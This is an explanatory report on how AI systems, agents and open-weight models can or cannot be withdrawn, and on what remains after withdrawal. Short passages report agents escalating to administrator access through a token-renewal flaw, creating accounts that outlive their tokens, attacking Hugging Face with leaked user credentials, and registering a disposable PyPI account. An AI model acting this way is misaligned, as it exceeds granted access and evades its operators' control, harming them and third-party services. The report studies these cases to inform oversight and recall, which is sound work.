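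In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) warns that an agent can pass a task to a sub-agent, which passes it to another, without any clear mechanism for narrowing the permissions at each step. Suppose a person lets an agent read a calendar and send invitations. A sub-agent that only has to find a free afternoon should receive permission to read, and a record of the handover should name both the agent and the person. If the person later withdraws consent, a service can follow the chain and refuse requests from every agent in it. This requires every service in the chain to use compatible records, and South considers existing standards much better suited to one organisation's systems than to work that spans several.

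Coordinated shutdown does little against an agent already outside its operator's reach. Lu acknowledges that it can stop only activity the evaluator still controls and can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system. The records would still help the operator tell that organisation what to look for.

### Expiry dates and the removal of access

An expiry date works without anyone having to notice a problem. A service gives an agent a token that is valid for a limited time, and the agent must renew it to continue. An entire agent can also have an expiry date, after which its accounts close unless a named person confirms that someone still needs the agent. In the stock model, expiry raises d for leftover access.

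South notes that long tasks may outlast an agent's first access token, so systems need a secure way to renew it. An expiry date achieves little if the agent can renew its own access indefinitely. But if a person must approve each renewal, a company with 2,000 agents and a 30-day limit would have to review about 67 requests a day. South expects people who face large numbers of such requests to approve them by reflex.

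OpenAI's agents got around this kind of limit because an operator's expiry dates apply only to access that the operator has granted. The agents obtained administrator access through a flaw in the part of Artifactory that renews tokens, and one of them then created an account that did not depend on the original token.

Expiry dates can still work against an agent that has escaped, if the organisation under attack sets them. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found in a public dataset still worked. If they had expired, the agent could not have used them, no matter who was controlling it. Shorter lifetimes would inconvenience ordinary Hugging Face users, who would have to renew their credentials more often.

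A company can remove an agent's identities much as it closes a departing employee's accounts. It lists its agents in a central directory connected to its services, and deletes an agent's entry when it retires the agent. The connected services then close the agent's accounts. South recommends existing business standards for this. It is probably the cheapest of these measures for a company that already manages its staff accounts this way, and it deals with forgotten accounts, which are a common kind of leftover.

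Deleting an agent's identity from an organization's directory can't remove an account that was never listed there. Claude Mythos 5 registered with PyPI using a free, disposable email address, and no directory at Anthropic would have listed that account. An agent may also be using somebody else's identity, in which case deleting its own doesn't end that access.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier is meant to let other people know which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. An issuer would check who operates the agent, then give the agent a credential that is hard to forge. The agent would present this credential to each service it uses, and the service would record it with the agent's actions. If something went wrong, the service could ask the issuer to name the operator, and the issuer could cancel the credential everywhere at once.

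South explains that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. South proposes explicit delegation, so that the service sees an agent acting on behalf of a particular person. If a well-behaved agent made a mistake, the service could then contact its operator within minutes. By contrast, Hugging Face went several days without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

It would not have helped Hugging Face, though, because the agents entered with real users' credentials, and an agent that steals someone's identity has no reason to show its own. Another difficulty is that some agents operate a web browser as a person would, which South notes lets them bypass the controls on interfaces meant for programs.

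Identifiers work against such agents only where services refuse anyone who doesn't present one. PyPI could require every publisher to prove that they are either a human or an identified agent. This might have stopped Mythos 5, but it would also prevent programmers from publishing free software under a pseudonym, and some of them have good reasons to hide their names.

Giving an agent a single identifier also creates a privacy problem for the agent's user. If the agent books a medical appointment, writes to a divorce lawyer and orders groceries, anyone who holds the records can connect all three. The issuer could give the agent a different identifier for each service so that only the issuer could connect them, but the issuer's list of identifiers would be very sensitive, and a thief or a government might want it.

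The delays at Anthropic make this worse. If someone discovers in August what an agent did in January, the act can be traced only if the service has kept its records for at least six months. A shorter storage limit would protect more people but leave no evidence of acts discovered late.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that if a bank logged every step its agents take while signing up clients, storing and processing the logs would be impractical, and the data would be spread across several companies that don't share it. Their argument is about monitoring, but it also applies to identifiers, which help trace an agent only if services log them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more detailed logs for high-risk agents and a common log format with privacy rules built in from the start, including who may read the logs and how long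 a company may keep them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that screening can be done with much less computing. The company reduced the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged. Agreeing on a common identifier may be harder than paying for it. South warns that vendors could each develop their own system, which would make developers repeat integration work and leave weaknesses between the systems.

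### Agents without an owner

All of these measures assume that somebody is responsible for the agent, but owners die, companies dissolve, and people lose their passwords. This probably matters less than it seems for most agents, because they run on rented computers and the hosting company eventually switches them off when the owner's card stops working. Published code and accounts at free services can last longer.

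*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents for which this would not work. These agents run on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by thousands of independent computers, and hold their own cryptocurrency. They earn money by trading or selling services and spend it on the computing they need to run. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun, launched in 2024, as an existing example. An agent that runs out of money only freezes, and anyone can revive it by sending more. Blockchains are designed to make software hard to stop. In 2016, halting one program required a contested change to the entire Ethereum network.

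A fictional technical standard dated 2035 requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When an official registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified people vote on a new steward. If too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to exploit their own rules. Thieves could bribe the people who certify deaths and take over the agents of someone who is still alive. A contract that transfers valuable property when a particular person dies might give somebody a reason to kill that person. More checks would make both harder, but would also raise the value of a fake identity. In their last example, all the paperwork is in order, but an agent has become its own heir by hiring people to pass the identity checks on its behalf.

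This is speculative design, and Hu and Fangting worked out the moves in dialogue with language models. It doesn't show how many ownerless agents exist or whether they do any harm. But it identifies a weakness in any rule that requires an owner, because anyone enforcing it can check only whether the records name one.

Hu and Fangting also suggest a quarantine that doesn't require the agent to have an owner. Websites can stop listing an agent's services, and the companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze its funds. This could work on an agent that no one can reach directly, if it still needs to trade with people who cooperate with the quarantine. It also needs less new infrastructure than a general system of identifiers, because blockchain wallet addresses are already public. An agent could open a new wallet, but it would have to move its money there before anyone froze it, and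 the transfer would normally be public too.

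## Can a released model or its outputs be taken back?

Even an ownerless agent needs somebody to pay for its computing. An open-weight model is a file, so it costs almost nothing to keep and lasts as long as anyone has a copy.

In August 2024 the company Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, researchers at Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Its developers had trained it on LAION, an index of online images in which the same researchers found links to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the index down in December 2023 and released a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links deleted. Cleaning the index did nothing to models that developers had already trained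 on it, so David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of these "tainted models" too. (Runway described its removal as a planned retirement of models that nobody was maintaining.)

The withdrawal seems to have achieved little. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, ranked the models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. An entry named "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second, behind DeepSeek-R1, with 2.4%, and an "archive" version had another 1.1%. The names and dates suggest that other users had re-uploaded the withdrawn model. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since some software fetches old models automatically, but the model was clearly still easy to get.

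### How copies multiply

People who download a model can also change it. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, or train an adapter, a small add-on that alters its behaviour. They can quantize it, storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines, or merge it with other models by combining their parameters. Many then upload the result, and other people modify that version in turn.

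*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 documented derivatives over five generations. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those 18, both fine-tuned versions. If IBM had deleted its original, anyone could still have built on either of those two.

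The number of models is growing quickly. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, about 44% more than Laufer and colleagues had found. Neither total shows how many models derive from another, and many are probably abandoned experiments. Longpre and colleagues found that models with fewer than 200 downloads made up more than half of all models but only 2.4% of downloads.

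Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of intermediaries, who convert other people's models into more convenient formats rather than training their own. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Their copies stay available when the original developer deletes its own page. But having so many downloads go through three groups could also help, because a developer that found a serious flaw could reach more than a fifth of new downloads by writing to them, though it still wouldn't reach anyone who already had the file.

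*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" once the parameters are public. In the stock model, the developer can reduce its own contribution to *a*, but other people keep making copies, and *d* depends mostly on how soon they lose interest. Longpre and colleagues observe that a better or more efficient model usually appears well within a year. Some models stay popular much longer, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out in 2022.

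### Tracing a model's descendants

A manufacturer that recalls a car has a list of buyers. The nearest equivalent for AI models is lineage tracing, or working out which models derive from which. On Hugging Face, this relies mostly on tags that uploaders add, naming the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees of models, so a derivative appears in a tree only if its maker documented it. About a third of the models had no model card, the page that normally describes a model and its risks, and derivatives tended to have shorter cards than their parents.

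The terms of use can also get lost as a model is modified. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives drift from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones, sometimes contrary to the terms of the original. A developer might forbid some use of its model, and a user of a derivative three generations later might find a licence that allows it.

Ancestry can also show in a model's parameters. A fine-tuned model usually starts as an exact copy of its parent and changes only slightly, so an investigator who has both files can compare them. Laufer and colleagues mention research that used this approach to predict a family's structure and found that models with larger parameters tend to sit higher up the tree. The approach doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, but it does require the file, so it can't place a fine-tuned model that a company runs on its own servers, showing the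 public only its answers.

Even with a complete tree, a developer would only know whom to warn. Hugging Face could remove every model in the tree, but it couldn't delete the copies on users' computers.

### Releasing slowly, and removing knowledge first

Since a developer can't recall a published model, it has to take precautions before full release. One is to release the model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest to the largest, and looked for signs of misuse along the way. It could have stopped after any size, but it couldn't have taken back those already published. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers for a year before publishing the parameters. This gives slow effects time to appear while the developer can still withdraw the model, although it reveals little about what people will do once they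 can modify it.

Some developers "gate" a model, letting people download it only after they accept conditions or give their details. Longpre and colleagues report that gated models account for over 3.6% of downloads. When users have to identify themselves, the developer gets a list of them, similar to the car manufacturer's list of buyers, but anyone on the list can upload an ungated copy.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning what the developer would later want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and filtered the training text for some of them. In the stricter version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was 8.42% of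 the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, they ran the flagged documents in the final stage through a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps or fewer. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Filtering caused no measurable loss of knowledge in other subjects.

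The tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions, which are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

Filtering leaves a large gap, however, because the filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. Adding circuit breaking closed this gap, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage with a search tool might not need the model, which makes the gap less serious where the information is easy to find. The gap is more serious if the model can combine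 passages that the person couldn't.

The results also don't show that filtering would stop a determined attacker. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and many companies and some criminals could easily use more computing power than that. The models were small, and the tests covered knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to build one. Filtering also suits problems that come from identifiable documents. A developer can't use it to stop a model from inventing references, because that behavior probably doesn't come from particular documents. And filtering can't change models that are already public, including other developers' unfiltered models.

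### The case for open release

A released model's permanence prevents a recall, but it also protects people who rely on the model. When a developer retires a hosted model, every service built on it has to change, and researchers can no longer repeat their experiments on it. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as its users want. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that other researchers could study the effects of removing part of the training data, which would be much harder through a company's interface.

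Open models also let outsiders find and fix flaws without the developer's permission and spread control over the technology more widely. By Longpre and colleagues' count, companies' share of downloads on Hugging Face fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Much of what people download is useful and routine. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, presumably for content moderation.

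O'Brien and colleagues also list decentralised access among the benefits of open-weight models, so even researchers who work on the risks of these models accept that keeping models closed has drawbacks. The disagreement is about which models are safe enough to release permanently. If a new model can do only what existing open models already do, releasing it adds little risk, and withholding it mostly hurts legitimate users. If it has a dangerous ability that no open model has, a mistaken release can't be undone, and the developer has to decide using the kind of incomplete tests that missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. The developer can also be wrong about which case applies.

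### Traits that pass through training data

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can switch the model off everywhere at once. By then, though, other developers may have trained their own models on its outputs, either deliberately or by collecting web text that contained them.

The oddest example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They gave one model, the "teacher", a trait such as an obsession with cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model, the "student", only on the numbers it produced. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. They found this effect only when both models started from the same base model.

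Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment mainly with the open-weight model Qwen. They generated 10,000 lists from each teacher, kept only those made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that "loved" wolves.

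This figure depended heavily on details. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small adapter. The size of the adapter, its rank, made a large difference:

| Rank of the adapter | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters instead of an adapter. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. With no system prompt, the student that had reached 50.4% mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. But when Qwen was trained and tested with system prompts identifying it as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of this training method and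 an unreliable way for traits to spread.

That conclusion is well supported for the small open-weight models tested. It is less certain for the OpenAI models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. They trained those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies.

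If the effect does occur in practice, it is most likely to appear among related models, because they share a base model and developers often use one to produce training data for another. A developer who withdrew a flawed model would then have to find out which others had learned from its outputs. Reading those outputs wouldn't help, since a list of random numbers looks the same whichever animal the teacher prefers. Another group, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the student picks up the trait from the few places where it would have chosen a different number from the teacher. Ignoring those places during training removed the effect, but a developer has to suspect a problem before trying this.

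### Model collapse

A more general worry is that models trained on other models' outputs will get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues popularised the idea in 2024 as *model collapse*. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their work as showing that rare events vanish from the model's output early on, and that the output later narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

The simplest case involves a single quantity, such as people's height, that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Take M measurements, estimate the mean and variance from them, and then throw the measurements away. Draw M new values from the estimated curve, estimate again, and repeat. The standard method, maximum likelihood, calculates the variance around the sample's own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this underestimates the variance slightly. On average,

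expected new variance = (1 − 1/M) × old variance

The shortfall compounds. With M = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 generations an average of about 37% remains (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

| Measurements per generation (M) | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

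Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that collapse still occurs when the variance estimate is corrected to be right on average, by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. The average variance over many runs then stays level, but the variance in every run eventually goes to zero. This happens because random rises and falls multiply, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average level.

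Suresh and colleagues also find that collapse is slow when samples are large. For the normal distribution, the number of generations it takes is roughly proportional to the sample size, M. A word that occurs λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. After ten generations, this minimum is more than 99.99% for a word that occurred 100 times, but only about 10% for a word that occurred once. Rare names, minority dialects and unusual facts are therefore lost first.

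All of this assumes that each generation throws away the previous data, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on everything so far. Replacing the stories made each generation worse, until the text became garbled. Keeping them all prevented this. (The "original" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping early data, not of human data in particular.)

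They also proved the result for a simple linear model. When the data accumulate, each new generation makes up a smaller share of the whole, and the error added by generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error is bounded. If a developer instead replaces the data each time with a larger set of synthetic data, the added error shrinks only in proportion to 1/i, and the total grows without limit, though very slowly.

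Training on accumulated data only partly protects models from getting worse. In an experiment with images of faces, models trained this way still declined slowly. They kept broad differences between faces but stopped producing details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new real data after the start, whereas the web keeps gaining human writing as well as AI text. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a mixture of real and synthetic data that the developer can't tell apart. They show that for a normal distribution, the estimates eventually converge on the true values if each new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimates converge as fast as they would with real data alone, up to a constant factor. Above half, they converge more slowly, and the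 rate can be arbitrarily slow.

By their results, if a developer starts with 100 real measurements, keeps them, and adds only synthetic data, the expected variance never falls below 98% of its true value. Replacing the data, as in the table above, leaves 37% after 100 generations. Without new real data, the estimates never fully reach the truth even if the original measurements are kept.

Other researchers still give stronger warnings. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. The conflict is partly about definitions, since a model that stops improving as it gets more data hasn't "collapsed" in the table's sense of losing nearly all its variety. According to *Context Collapse*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that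 researchers use the term for several different failures, and that many of the catastrophic ones depend on unrealistic training setups. The evidence for rapid collapse under normal practice is weak, but a gradual loss of rare material seems plausible.

Model collapse is also a different problem from the false references. Keeping all the old data prevents collapse by diluting each generation's errors, but the errors remain in the data. A false reference that enters the collection in 2025 stays there, and a model can learn it in 2030 and still be excellent overall.

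### Labels and watermarks

If developers could recognise AI-generated material, they could leave it out of training data or give it less weight. This requires *provenance*, a record of where a model, a dataset or a piece of content came from. Content can be labelled with a visible notice, information stored in the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect.

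Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 kept the starting date of 2 August 2026 for systems that reach the market on or after that day, but gave older systems until 2 December 2026. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, advises its members that content published before the rules apply doesn't need a label afterwards. The most widely used systems were on the market well before August 2026, so several years of unmarked output will stay unmarked.

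China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the provider. Online platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn users if content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. The rules can therefore affect some copies after they have spread, because a platform can add a notice to an unlabelled file when somebody uploads it again. The EU's marking duty applies to the company that provides the system, at the time the content is made.

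Some generated content cannot be identified by its metadata or a watermark. A screenshot of an image does not preserve the image's metadata, and rewriting a paragraph can destroy a watermark in its wording. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can switch off a watermark that the software adds during generation. Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection of generated content as an unsolved problem.

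A label also doesn't show whether the content is correct. A correctly labeled answer could still contain a false reference, and the label would probably be lost when a researcher copied just that reference into a manuscript.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as well as data. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. The reasoning is that a company that deletes only the data still benefits from having taken it.

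Such an order works well when the company holds the only copy. In the stock model, it then ends that AI model's contribution completely. But the order binds only the companies it names. If Everalbum had published its models for download, deleting its own files would not have removed other people's copies. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went somewhat further. It required the company to delete the images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same. This depends on knowing who the recipients are, which is realistic for a few business partners but not for anonymous downloads.

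Deleting a model also destroys what it learned from lawful data and takes it away from its lawful users, even if only 1% of its training data was unlawful. This may be right for a small facial recognition system built mostly on disputed photos, but it would be much harder to justify for a general model with millions of users. A regulator who expects that objection may hesitate to ask for deletion.

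### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove particular data or abilities from a trained model without destroying the rest. The sure method is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, but retraining a large model after every complaint costs far too much. So researchers have developed many shortcuts that adjust the finished model until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge.

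A model can retain knowledge that it no longer shows. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, so a little further training can revive them. They also review unlearning and report that current methods are open to attack and prone to side effects, and that it is hard to tell whether they have worked. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, which they had selected as the strongest existing defence against tampering.

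A shortcut may still be good enough for a hosted model. Users who can't change the parameters can't easily remove the wrapper, and the developer can replace the model for everyone on the same day. The developer can also repeat the procedure if somebody finds a way around it.

The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Those who want the ability that was removed will keep the old file, and many others will never hear about the change. Intermediaries and makers of derivatives would have to redo their work on the new version, and people who had built on a derivative would have to wait for its maker to update it.

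## What remains in organisations and people after a system is withdrawn?

An organisation that deletes its only copy of an AI system still has the records, routines and staff that took shape around it. Frimpong defines "AI debris" as the institutional, social and technical remnants of a system that continue to influence decisions, legitimacy and ability after people stop using it. He writes mainly about failed systems, but notes that debris can also build up around successful ones.

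He distinguishes debris from technical debt, the extra work created later by shortcuts that engineers take during development. Engineers can reduce technical debt by improving a running system, but they can't do this once the system is withdrawn. Aviation and medicine have established ways to investigate failures, but these suit a physical device with an identifiable fault better than a habit that persists after the software is gone.

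### Six kinds of debris

Frimpong sorts debris into six kinds and gives each a question that an auditor could in principle answer from evidence.

| Kind | What persists | Identifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody owns | Can the institution name who is responsible for repairs today? |
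| Capability | Lost skill | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Data | Mislabelled or contaminated records | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Equity | Unrepaired harm to identifiable people | Do particular people still bear harm from its past decisions? |

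Withdrawing one system can leave several kinds of debris. A hospital has procedural debris if its nurses still wait for an alert that no longer comes. It also has capability debris if they no longer recognise the symptoms on their own, and rewriting the procedure won't fix that.

Frimpong gives several reasons why debris lasts. Staff remember a system's thresholds as good practice. Its outputs enter the records, where later readers take them for facts, and performance targets come to depend on its speed. Managers may keep defending its decisions to avoid blame, and people who relied on it lose confidence in their own judgement.

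The questions are better for finding a problem than for showing that AI caused it. The data question is fairly reliable for showing cause, because a record either carries the system's label or doesn't. But staff who can't do a task competently today may never have been able to, so an auditor would need to know how they performed before the system arrived.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

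From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. Frimpong cites Amnesty International's finding that the algorithm used dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately targeted families with a migration background. He also cites the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, which concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The authority had often made these families repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

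Official counts have since risen. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each. Some families also lost their children to youth protection services after the debts overwhelmed them. Amnesty counted more than 1,600 such cases in 2021, and Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* now reports more than 2,000 children.

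The algorithm ran for about six years, and repairing the damage will take at least as long. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), official answers to the lower house of parliament, the redress operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. That is about €158,000 for each recognised parent, roughly four times the average award, because the operation also pays off debts, supports children and former partners, and employs the people who assess claims. The government has budgeted more than €11 billion in total.

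The victims were hard to identify even though they came forward themselves. In a quick first check, officials failed to recognise 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, whom they accepted after a fuller assessment. The fuller assessment gave officials more time and information and let parents tell their own story.

The redress agency found it even harder to decide cases on time. Courts ordered it to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that financial penalties no longer worked as an incentive, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges. By then more than 20,000 parents had also claimed for further damage, such as lost income. The foundation that handles many of these claims settles about 300 a month, but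 would need to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss this target, and that another year would cost about €200 million.

Poor records have made it hard to check whether compensation went to the right parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had received it wrongly. The government rejects this. The dispute is partly about parents who may have qualified because officials could not show that the authority had written to them before it stopped their benefit. Postal records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent replied. The government says that only repeating every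 assessment could settle the matter, and it refuses to put parents through that.

These figures cover the whole affair, and nobody has worked out how much of the damage the algorithm caused. A parent can qualify for compensation because officials stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case or cut it over the slightest irregularity, whether or not the algorithm selected that parent. The algorithm helped decide whom officials investigated, and the officials' strictness determined how much an investigation could harm a family.

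Frimpong's questions also suit the case less well than he suggests. He counts the cabinet's resignation as legitimacy debris, but a resignation in 2021 doesn't show whether people distrust the tax authority now. For accountability debris, he cites reports from 2021 that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payment. By the end of 2025 the government had made 43,301 payments of at least €30,000. It also has a state secretary for the redress operation, so it can name who is responsible, although thousands of people are still waiting. The evidence for equity debris is much stronger, because many identifiable families were still living with the consequences years after the algorithm stopped.

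### Amazon's hiring tool

There is almost no public evidence of what followed the withdrawal of Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which the company developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool gave job applicants one to five stars, using patterns from ten years of hiring decisions. Most of the people hired had been men, and the model learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Frimpong relies on a 2018 Reuters investigation, which reported that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon abandoned the project when it could not reliably correct the bias, though a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018.

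Amazon has published no review of what happened afterwards, and no independent auditor examined the tool. Frimpong acknowledges that he infers any lasting influence on Amazon's recruiters from how such systems generally work. He treats the missing evidence as informative because journalists documented the bias in detail, while almost nobody documented its consequences. This gap supports his complaint about record-keeping but doesn't make the consequences any more likely.

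Even a study of Amazon's recruiters might not show whether the hiring tool still influenced them after the company withdrew it. The tool had learned its preference for men from their earlier decisions, so if they still favoured men, they could have been following the tool or doing what they had done before it.

### Loss of skill

Researchers have measured loss of skill most directly in colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors were all experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning,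 reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. But they didn't assign examinations to the two periods at random, so a seasonal change, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of it. The centres were also still using AI for other examinations, so the study measured how doctors worked when AI was briefly absent, which may differ from how they would work after it was withdrawn.

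A later Norwegian trial did remove the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

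| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have disappeared some time after doctors stopped using AI.

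Their trial can't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't measurably helped these doctors while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations each after the AI was removed. The inexperienced group had also gained well over a year of practice since the first period, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of trainees, even found that those who had learned with AI performed better later.

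Lost skill matters when a system fails, when its owner withdraws it, or when people have to notice its mistakes. It may not matter much if the system stays available and does the work well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must step in. If an organisation replaces a faulty system with a better one, its staff could therefore be less able to oversee the replacement.

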